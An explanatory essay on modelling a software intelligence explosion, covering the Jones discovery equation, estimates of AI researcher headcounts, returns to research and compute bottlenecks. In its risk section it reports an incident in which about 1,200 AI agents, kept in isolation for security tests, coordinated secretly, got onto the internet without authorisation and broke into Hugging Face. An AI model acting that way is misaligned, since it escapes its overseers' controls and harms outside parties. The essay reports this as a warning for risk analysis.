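# Whether AI research can be modelled as a growing population of AI researchers

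## Compute, researchers and the rate of discovery

Forecasts of very fast AI progress often assume that if a company can run a million copies of an AI system that does research as well as a person, it has in effect hired a million researchers. The copies would research AI itself and find ways to make it more capable and cheaper to run. The company could then run more copies on the same machines, and the larger group would find further improvements. A self-sustaining acceleration of this kind, without any new chips, is called a software intelligence explosion. Its starting conditions are no longer far-fetched. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

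Some people count AI copies as workers and use their number in a standard economic model of discovery. Others argue that research also needs computers for experiments, time, human judgement and fresh data, which more workers do not supply, and that the scarcest of these will limit the rate of discovery.

### Three uses of compute

An AI developer divides its limited computing power, or compute, among three jobs, one of which is training models. To train a model, the developer passes vast amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output improves. At the largest scale, this can take three months or more. The trained model is a file that the developer can copy at almost no cost.

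Each running copy of an AI researcher occupies chips. Inference compute (Z in the equations) is the compute that runs finished models, and it determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run at once. Experiment compute (K) is used to test ideas. Someone who thinks they have a better way to train a model usually checks by training one small model with the change and another without it, then comparing the two.

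Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat all three as separate inputs to AI progress and observe that laboratories often use a large part of their compute for experiments. The more chips a company uses to run AI researchers, the fewer it has left for experiments. Outsiders know little about how the leading laboratories divide their budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues list that division among the biggest unknowns in the subject.

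Counting tokens gives a way to convert computing power into a number of working researchers. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one, and a language model produces all its output one token at a time, including the notes and code it writes on the way to an answer. For a given model, each token takes a roughly predictable amount of calculation, so a stock of inference compute can produce a roughly predictable number of tokens a day. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate something like ten trillion tokens a day. They also use a benchmark of AI research tasks in which runs of up to eight hours took an average of 500,000 tokens, and they treat one such run as a person's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a headcount in the millions.

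### The discovery equation

A headcount is only worth something if it is possible to say how discovery responds to it. Here both camps reason from the same equation, or from some variant of it. It comes from the economics of growth, where Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to repair a fault in earlier models. Those models made the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of researchers, so a growing research workforce should have brought ever faster growth, and the record of the industrialised economies showed nothing of the sort. In the notation that later work on AI uses, Jones's modified version is

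dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas in Jones's economy and software efficiency in the AI version, meaning how much AI performance a fixed amount of compute yields. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, so A rose 700-fold by that measure. The left side of the equation, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. L is research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of a single researcher.

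The exponent λ, the parallelisation penalty, determines how much discovery speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If a laboratory goes from 1,000 researchers to a million, all equally able, discovery runs a thousand times faster with λ = 1, about 32 times faster with λ = 0.5 (1,000^0.5), and less than six times faster with λ = 0.25. The usual reason to expect a value below 1, and the one Jones (2004) gives in *Growth and Ideas*, is that people duplicate work by unknowingly pursuing the same idea. A million human researchers would also duplicate work, so a low λ makes a million AI copies less valuable to the company but does not make them less like a million people.

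The exponent β, the difficulty of ideas, determines how the pace of research changes as A rises. Suppose the number of researchers stays constant and software efficiency has just taken one year to double. With β = 0, every later doubling also takes a year. With β = 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the next takes two years and the one after that four. With β = 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. Jones, who writes φ for 1−β, uses the analogy of a pond with only 100 fish, where every catch may make the next one harder. Strictly, the analogy fits only when β is above 1, because a researcher then adds less to A each year in absolute terms. When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still make researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders, but not by enough to keep A growing at the same percentage rate.

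Engineers have kept doubling the density of computer chips about every two years, but Charles I. Jones and three co-authors found that this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Jones reports the finding in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, a web page of his abstracts.

For A to keep doubling at equal intervals, the workforce has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) with every doubling, which is twofold if both exponents are 1 and fourfold if β is 1 and λ is 0.5. A human economy needs more people to supply these extra researchers, so Jones (1998) concluded in *Growth* that exponential growth cannot last in this model without a growing population. The number of AI researchers can grow without more people, since better software lets the same chips run more of them. If L rises in step with A, progress accelerates whenever λ/β, the returns to research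 (r), exceeds 1.

The equation has no term for experiment compute. Jones explained in *Growth and Ideas* that he left physical capital out of the production of ideas to simplify the model, and that his results have close analogues in a version that includes it. The omission is reasonable in his economy because capital accumulates as output grows. It is much harder to justify for a software intelligence explosion, which is assumed to happen with a fixed stock of chips.

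### From population to machines

The idea that more people make more discoveries is at least three centuries old. Jones quotes the early economist William Petty, who wrote in 1682 that one "ingenious curious man" was more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, models the whole of human history by assuming that each person has the same chance of inventing something whatever the size of the population. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to the number of people (λ = 1 and β = 0). Technology also limits how many people the land can support. Together, these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population should be proportional to its size. Kremer's figures start with 125,000 people in 1,000,000 B.C., when the population grew by about 0.0003 per cent a year. By A.D. 1 there were 170 million people,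 growing by 0.06 per cent a year, and by 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2 per cent.

The fit is loose, since between the first two of those dates population rose about 1,400-fold and its growth rate only about 190-fold. That is closer to what Kremer derives for β = 1, where the growth rate is roughly proportional to the two-thirds power of population and would have risen about 120-fold. Estimates of prehistoric population are very rough, so the difference matters little. His comparison of regions that had no contact with one another is perhaps better evidence. The regions that began with more people went on to have faster technological change. The feedback loop weakened in the late twentieth century, when population growth levelled off. Kremer's explanation is that population growth falls once incomes get high enough, a limit that does not apply to copies of software.

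The machine half of the idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His argument depends on the machine's ability, not on the number of machines. Cunningham and colleagues dispute the word "unquestionably" because the explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find, or if the cycle of machines designing better machines hits a bottleneck, an input whose shortage limits output however much of the others there is.

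Ray Solomonoff, who worked on mechanising inductive reasoning, quantified the argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He noted that the cost of computing was halving about every four years and assumed that this pace was proportional to the size of the computer science community, at most several thousand people. The first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train and the next one cheap, because memory contents can be copied quickly between machines. When the artificial community matched the human one, the halving time would fall to two years, and further machines would shorten it further.

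Solomonoff's equations reach infinity in a finite time for any positive budget, and the date depends little on the budget. If a year's spending buys, at starting prices, machines equal to the whole human community, infinity comes after 4.6 years. With a budget one hundredth as large, it comes after 21.5 years. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and he settled for a forecast of at least hundredfold growth over 11 years on a budget between those two. In an afterthought he suggested, in effect, that λ for machines might be above 1, since the parts of one large machine can share what they know far more fully than two scientists can by talking.

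The roboticist Hans Moravec modelled this loop in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). In his model, a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate and each addition multiplies the speed of computers, so speed grows exponentially, as it had done for decades. If computers produce the knowledge instead, speed reaches infinity at a definite date. Moravec thought his assumption about knowledge and speed "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, but he found that a much weaker assumption gave the same result. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003) shows that if the rate of improvement is the current level raised to some power, any power above 1 leads to infinity in finite time. How far the power exceeds 1 affects only the date, which is one unit of time away for a power of 2 and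 ten units away for a power of 1.1.

The philosopher Toby Ord credits both men with letting the research workforce grow with the efficiency of the computers it runs on, as recent economic models of AI also do. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that if A measures only efficiency, such models describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of workers grows but their ability stays the same. They leave out the ever more intelligent machines that Good described. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research on making themselves more intelligent. Solomonoff's equations and Moravec's first version instead overstate growth, because both set β at zero and so assume that the next idea is no harder to find than the last.

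### Why the answer bears on risk

If a million copies do amount to a million researchers, AI could improve faster than people can respond. Chan and colleagues worry about this especially where defence depends on physical work. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. They also expect human oversight to weaken as people do less of the research, which would make it easier for a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those of its makers, to corrupt its successors. As a warning they cite an incident in which OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got on to the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan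 and colleagues also worry that a state or company that pulled ahead might escape the checks that rivals and other branches of government now provide. They call all of this uncertain, partly because laboratory experiments and supply chains would still take time and AI might speed up safety research too. Ord adds that bigger jumps between one model and the next would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. These fears are about as old as the equations. Solomonoff compared the shock to receiving relativity, cars, rockets, nuclear weapons and computers in a single year, and Good made his hopes for the first ultraintelligent machine conditional on its being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

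## The case for counting AI systems as a growing research workforce

Solomonoff and Moravec had to guess most of the numbers in their equations. Today's proponents can take some of them from records of computing budgets, research staff and software progress. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if the stock of chips stopped growing on the day AI systems could do every task in AI research. They expect progress to jump, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it has ever had human employees. They also think there is a decent chance that progress would then keep accelerating, because better software would let the company run more AI researchers.

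The size of the initial jump depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run on the first day and how well those researchers work in parallel. Continued acceleration depends on whether the workforce grows quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and it could happen even with a small starting workforce.

### How many AI researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues divide OpenAI's ten trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per working day to estimate an AI workforce of 20 million. The right number of tokens for a working day could be ten times higher or lower, so they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers today.

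Chan and colleagues point out that the estimate holds only if an AI system as good as an expert costs no more to run than current systems. The figure of 500,000 tokens is an average over all the test runs, including those that did not achieve what a person would have achieved in the time. The calculation also assumes that every token goes to research, although OpenAI uses much of its inference compute to serve customers.

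Chan and colleagues took their method from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily supply of tokens in two ways. The first used the chips that OpenAI probably uses to run models, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s. Dividing the number of calculations these chips can usefully perform in a day by the number GPT-5 probably needs for one token gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second used traffic. ChatGPT sends about 4 billion messages a day at about 4,000 tokens each, which comes to about 20 trillion tokens with an allowance for customers who reach the model through other software. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

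Epoch AI then needed to know how many tokens make up a day's work. One approach uses the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute, which is 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Another uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In these tests, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimates 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only the tasks AI systems can already do.

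In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave a much higher figure of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon working at ten or more times human speed. He counted the larger stock of chips that he thought companies would own by the time AI matched people. He assumed that the cost of a token would stay roughly flat as models improved, because GPT-4 was cheaper to use than GPT-3 had been at its release. He also put human thought at only 100 tokens a minute, so an eight-hour day takes about a tenth of the tokens that Chan and colleagues allow.

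| Estimate | Tokens in one working day | Workers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 500,000 | 20 million | Expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems |
| Epoch AI, human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million | A token from GPT-5 is worth a token of human thought |
| Epoch AI, software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million | Token use on one-hour tasks scales up to a full day |
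| Epoch AI, human brain | Not used | 100,000 | An AI worker needs as much computing as a brain, about 10^15 calculations a second |
| Aschenbrenner | 48,000 | 100 million | Flat cost per token, and a future stock of chips |

Epoch AI's estimates in the table range from 100,000 to 80 million for the same chips. They differ almost entirely because of what counts as one researcher's work, so better information about OpenAI's hardware would not settle the disagreement. Even the lowest estimate is about ten times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts at the frontier laboratories, not all of whom do research.

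To avoid guessing at a company's inference budget, Eth and Davidson estimate how many copies of a model could run on the chips used to train it. Training takes far more compute than running one copy, so the same chips can run many copies once training ends. In 2025 they estimated that the chips needed to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The number rises because training compute grows faster than the compute needed to run each copy. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much data, training takes about 100 times the compute, but running each copy takes only about ten times as much. The chips needed for training can then run about ten times as many copies.

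Eth and Davidson also describe a case in which the effective headcount would be much smaller. The first AI systems to match experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, about as many as a large laboratory already has. Eth and Davidson expect this phase to pass quickly as efficiency improves. That is reasonable, but it makes the early headcount depend on the software progress that the headcount is supposed to explain. All these figures also assume that the millionth copy contributes as much as the first.

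### Train once, deploy many

Most companies are still buying chips, and a simple headcount of AI systems leaves out one effect of this growing stock of compute. Epoch AI attributes the effect to the fact that a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow. This makes it worthwhile to use tens of thousands of chips to train one model, even though each copy needs only a few dozen to run. Nobody could justify spending that much on one person's education, because it would still produce only one educated person.

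Suppose the company doubles its chips. If it uses the extra chips only to run more copies of its present model, its output doubles. If it also doubles the compute it uses for training, it gets a better model, and every copy produces more. To work out how much more, Epoch AI looks at techniques that trade training compute against the compute needed to run a model. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, which takes more training compute but less compute per answer. Or it can train a model with less compute and have it reason step by step, or make many attempts and keep the best, which takes more compute each time the model runs.

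In the discovery equation's notation, with T for training compute, output is then proportional to Z × T^γ. A developer that uses ten times as much training compute can cut inference compute by a factor of 10^γ. Epoch AI earlier estimated γ at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If γ is 1, a company that doubles both Z and T gets four times the output from twice the chips.

The exchange works only within limits, often over a few factors of ten in either direction. Epoch AI notes that it cannot go on forever, since a system that kept getting more output from each chip would eventually have to write a token with less than one calculation. Within those limits, the effect can accelerate growth even if nobody discovers anything. In a simple imaginary economy where AI systems only manufacture chips and γ is 1, each doubling of the chip stock doubles its growth rate.

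With the number of chips fixed, neither Z nor T can grow in this way, but software can have a similar effect. If a training method needs half the compute, a company can train its next model as if it had twice the chips, and γ measures how much extra research labour the better model provides.

### The loop with a fixed stock of chips

Let c be the compute that one AI researcher needs when A, software efficiency, equals 1. Better software divides this requirement by A, so the number of researchers that fit on a given amount of inference compute is

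L = ZA/c

Putting this into the discovery equation, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

(1/A) dA/dt = δ (Z/c)^λ A^(λ−β)

With Z fixed, everything on the right except the last factor is constant, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if r is less than 1.

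The headcount affects only the constant. A company that can run 20 million AI researchers starts faster than one that can run 100,000, but the condition for acceleration is the same for both. The thousandfold disagreement over headcounts therefore affects how soon an explosion would matter, but not whether one would happen.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with an imaginary set of chips that can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, after which the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. Each later doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one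 before, so infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, since each doubling takes more papers than the last. In the discovery equation with λ = 1, r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

Progress can be very fast for a while even as it slows. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think this roughly matches what the leading developers now gain in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. This improvement would happen when AI systems could already do their developers' jobs.

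Chan and colleagues compare the loop with the growth of the human research population. The price of a given level of language model performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of this decline comes from cheaper hardware, but much of it comes from software. At these rates, an automated workforce would grow a hundredfold in several months to a few years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

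The substitution L = ZA/c is exact only if A measures how efficiently a finished model runs. Most measurements of software progress instead record how much less compute it takes to train a model to a given standard. Better training makes AI researchers more capable, but it is not obvious how many ordinary researchers each one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, which amounts to setting γ to 1. They call this assumption potentially questionable.

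Davidson thinks the true figure is higher. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he and Houlden estimate from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of the workforce. L then grows with the square of A, and the condition for acceleration becomes twice as easy to meet. More capable systems might even do things that no number of weaker researchers could, as Chan and colleagues point out.

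### Estimating the returns to research

No laboratory has yet automated all of its research, so every estimate of r comes from people. The method uses growth rates. Suppose the number of researchers and the efficiency of software both grow at steady rates, g_L and g_A. In the discovery equation, the growth rate of A can stay constant only if the extra researchers speed up discovery exactly as fast as the growing difficulty of ideas slows it down, which means λ × g_L = β × g_A. Rearranging gives

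r = λ/β = g_A/g_L

If a field's software efficiency doubles three times while its workforce doubles twice, r is 1.5.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the same theory to several kinds of software, with more elaborate statistics. Epoch AI and Eth and Davidson report the results as follows.

| Field | Central estimate of r | What "efficiency" means |
|---|---|---|
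| Computer chess | 0.83 | Computing time saved at equal playing strength |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Speed of solving a class of optimisation problems |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Compute needed for training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of experience needed for training |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | Speed of solving a class of logic problems |

Chess has the lowest value and the best data. Stockfish is a strong chess program that volunteers develop in public, and its developers estimate the gain in playing strength from each update, so Epoch AI had a detailed history of progress. The standard error is 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1, but the central estimate is below 1, where progress fades. Epoch AI gives chess more weight than the other fields. One could object that it measured research effort there by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes,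 and a test is closer to an experiment than to a person.

For the other four fields, Epoch AI had only an average growth rate for efficiency. It started from a broad guess about the parameters and adjusted it to fit that rate, measuring labour by the number of authors who had published on the subject. All four central estimates are above 1, but none is significantly so. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. The same approach gives about 0.25 for the American economy as a whole, so software has been unusually responsive to research effort even on the pessimistic figures.

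Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Two of the three 90 per cent intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values well below 1. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

Counting authors is a crude way to measure labour. Language models, for example, depend on a technique for building deep networks that came from computer vision, so counting only people who publish on language leaves out some of those responsible for the progress. Counting everyone in computer vision would include many who had nothing to do with it. The resulting estimate of r can be too high or too low. If the omitted contributors grew in number more slowly than those counted, labour grew more slowly than measured and r is higher than estimated.

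*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead uses growth in staff at the frontier laboratories, which it estimates at 0.86 a year in logarithmic terms, or a factor of about 2.4. For software, it mostly uses the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, which determines how many AI researchers fit on the chips. Its best direct measure, based on the prices of openly available models that reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science, is 1.17 a year in the same units. That alone would make r about 1.36. But the measure covers few models and a short period, so the paper averages it with three estimates of training efficiency and gets 0.92, which makes r about 1.07. This is so close to the threshold that a modest revision to either growth rate could put r on the other side.

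Eth and Davidson think such figures leave out too much. They note that better fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools add to the gains from basic training, and could up to double r. New abilities, which efficiency measures do not fully capture, could perhaps double it again. Their best guess for r under recent conditions is therefore about 1 to 4.

### From returns to a date

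The value of r determines whether progress accelerates. How quickly it accelerates also depends on the separate values of λ and β and on how long the first doubling takes. Chan and colleagues average the central values for Ho and Whitfill's three subfields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software efficiency then multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. For the pace to rise tenfold, software efficiency has to double about 8.5 times, a gain of roughly 370-fold. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, their estimate of the recent doubling time for training efficiency from software alone. The 8.5 doublings would take about 17 months in total, after which a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

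In the same equation, the infinitely many remaining doublings would together take another two months. The equation must stop being true at some point, partly because, as Chan and colleagues point out, people have to solve some problems in sequence and physical hardware can run only so fast. They also note that economists have tested such models against growth of a few per cent a year. Growth in an automated laboratory would be far outside that range.

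The estimated λ of 1.40 is a more immediate problem, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of discovery by 2.6. Its value is usually assumed to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Solomonoff suggested a higher value only for machines, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates are for people who publish papers. The most likely explanation is that the data cannot separate λ from β. If the data show only a steady trend, they determine only the ratio λ/β = r = g_A/g_L, so a λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.36.

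The dates are very different, though. With λ = 0.5 and the same r, each doubling raises the pace by only about 10 per cent. A tenfold increase in pace then needs about 24 doublings instead of 8.5, which take about 44 months if the first again takes 4.5 months. Software efficiency would have to improve about 15-million-fold. That might be possible, but progress would have much more time to run into a limit that the equation omits.

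Both calculations start from today's pace of discovery, so neither includes the immediate speedup that automation would bring. If a laboratory went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million and λ were 0.5, discovery would be 100 times faster from the first day and the first doubling would take less than two days, which few people who work on the question would believe.

### A forecast with a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden do include a jump, which they estimate by imagining a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900. Faster thinking does not cause duplication, so they apply a parallelisation penalty of 0.6 only to the thirtyfold increase in numbers. They also give experiment compute the same weight as labour and hold it constant, which roughly means taking the square root of the gain from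 labour. The result is a speed-up of about 15 times. Answers from five AI researchers in an earlier survey implied a speed-up of about 10 times for software. Davidson and Houlden choose a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems might already have found the easiest improvements by then.

After the jump, their model follows the discovery equation. The constant supply of experiment compute halves the exponent on labour from 0.6 to 0.3. With β at 0.25, r is 1.2 in the middle case, and they consider values from 0.4 to 3.6. Unlike Chan and colleagues, they also put a ceiling on software, at which r reaches zero. To place the ceiling, they compare AI training with human learning. A brain performs perhaps 10^24 calculations as a person grows up, and they suppose that training the first fully capable AI researchers would take 10^28. Software would therefore have to improve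 about ten-thousandfold to learn as efficiently as a person. They can think of many ways to learn more efficiently still, since a person hears and reads far less than an ideal student with a brain that size would, and spends much of the day on things unrelated to AI research. They put the ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the starting point and describe it as a massive remaining uncertainty.

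They then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60 per cent of the runs, more than three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year, and in about 20 per cent, more than ten years of progress did. Davidson and Houlden see this as a middle position between people who dismiss an intelligence explosion and people who expect one to be almost unlimited.

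The loop contributes less to these percentages than one would expect. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to growing compute, so software alone would have to make six years of progress at its recent rate to match three years of overall progress. If the pace of software progress jumped on the first day and then stayed level for a year, a sixfold jump would be enough. They treat each doubling of the jump's size between 2 and 32 as equally likely, which gives a jump of six or more a probability of about 60 per cent. Ten years of progress requires a jump of at least 20, which has a probability of about 17 per cent. Someone who expected the pace to stay constant after the jump would therefore make almost the same forecast. In the middle case the loop is very weak, because an r of 1.2 with these exponents adds only about 3.5 per cent to the pace at each doubling, and r falls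 below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. The forecast depends mostly on how much a sudden 900-fold increase in research labour would speed up progress, and the evidence on that is a handful of researchers' opinions and an assumed formula.

When Davidson and Houlden added the time needed to retrain each new model, their results hardly changed. When they let AI speed up research gradually over five years before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 per cent, probably because that version started with a higher r and a more distant ceiling. They held compute constant throughout, although they expect it to keep growing, which makes the forecast cautious. They say they put little faith in the specific numbers.

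### Returns measured while compute was growing

Davidson and Houlden reach their middle value of 1.2 for r by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes models more capable, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They then subtract 1 because the supply of compute for experiments would no longer be growing. Next they multiply by 9/16, which gives about 1.7, to account for researchers having always had new and larger scales of hardware to explore. The 9/16 comes from image recognition, where efficiency doubled every nine months on the usual measure but only every 16 months when OpenAI looked at a fixed level of performance. Finally, they subtract 0.5 for the easy discoveries that people will have made by 2030.

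The upward corrections multiply the original estimate by almost three, and the downward ones divide it by a little more than three. Most of these corrections are judgements, so another careful person could arrive at 0.8 or 2 without making a mistake. When Davidson and Houlden count only the gains that reduce the compute needed to run models, they get a value between 1 and 2.

The downward corrections matter most to critics of the model, because all the estimates of r come from years in which compute was growing very quickly. The formula r = g_A/g_L attributes all of g_A to researchers. If some of that progress came from laboratories running more and larger experiments every year, then researchers with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less, and the true r for a software intelligence explosion is lower. Chan and colleagues accept that this biases the estimates upwards. Their example is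 the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It performs much better than older designs when trained with a lot of compute, but only a little better when compute is scarce, so researchers with older computers would have had much less reason to adopt it. Epoch AI makes a similar point about the longer record. Hardware and software have improved at similar speeds, perhaps because better hardware lets people try more complicated ideas, so Epoch AI does not regard its own estimates as strong evidence that software could take off alone.

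Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If someone finds a way to train a model as good as GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments on that scale. They add that researchers can learn about large models from small experiments, as when OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. The strength of this reply depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Eth and Davidson do not claim to know, and they lower their estimate of r for fixed hardware from 1–4 to about 0.5–2.

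## The case that other inputs set the limit

Eth and Davidson allow for fixed hardware by lowering r, which still leaves room for progress to accelerate. Sceptics make the stronger objection that extra researchers add almost nothing if experiments, data, human decisions or time run short. Chan and colleagues, who take an explosion seriously, accept part of this objection and write that limits on the growth of compute or data may slow software progress.

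### How a scarce input caps research

A simple version of the argument is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, which holds that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with nine spent writing code and analysing results and one spent waiting for a trial model to finish training. If AI systems do the nine weeks of work ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 weeks, which is 5.3 times faster. If they do it a hundred times as fast, it takes 1.09 weeks, or 9.2 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI leaves the week of waiting, so the project can never run more than ten times faster. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the same proportions to argue that a single step that is hard to speed up is enough to slow a cycle of self-improvement.

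Amdahl's law assumes that every project uses the same mix of thinking and experiments. A laboratory with many researchers and few chips can change the mix, for example by planning each trial more carefully and running fewer of them. How much this helps depends on whether thinking and experiments are complements, which work together, or substitutes, which can replace each other. Taxis and drivers are complements, so a firm with ten taxis gains little from its hundredth driver. Gas and electric heating are substitutes.

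The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures where a pair of inputs falls between these extremes. If compute becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a firm with a σ of 0.7 will use about 7 per cent more compute per worker. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, and inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes. The standard formula for combining two inputs with a constant σ is

F = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

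K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and F is the research effort they produce together. Each is a multiple of today's amount, so all three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much experiments matter at today's mix of inputs. If a is 0.5, 1 per cent more experiment compute raises research effort by about half a per cent. A negative ρ gives a σ below 1.

If ρ = −0.4, σ is about 0.71. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, a thousandfold increase in labour lowers L^ρ from 1 to 0.063, and F is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.063)^(−2.5), or about 4.9. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ falls to zero but the compute term stays at 0.5, so research effort cannot rise above 0.5^(−2.5), about 5.7 times today's level. The next table gives the increase in research effort for other values of σ, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

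| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 270 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 5.7 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

Amdahl's law is the case where σ is 0.5 and a is the share of the work that nobody can speed up. That share is a half in the table and a tenth in the ten-week project.

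If F replaces L in the discovery equation, progress jumps when AI researchers arrive, but a ceiling on research effort then makes it slow down. Once labour is so plentiful that F barely responds to it, the extra researchers that better software provides add almost nothing to research effort, and r no longer matters. Ideas still get harder to find, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the last.

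### How low the ceiling is

Epoch AI made this argument about a software intelligence explosion. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used 0.7, a figure for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and concluded that an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson reconstructs the reasoning with the formula above. He has heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

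Davidson thinks these estimates are a poor guide. Economists usually observe places where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but an explosion would raise it by many factors of ten. Most of the estimates also measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, firms invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and estimates of σ are closer to 1. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. Finally, the estimates measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers could also become cleverer and faster.

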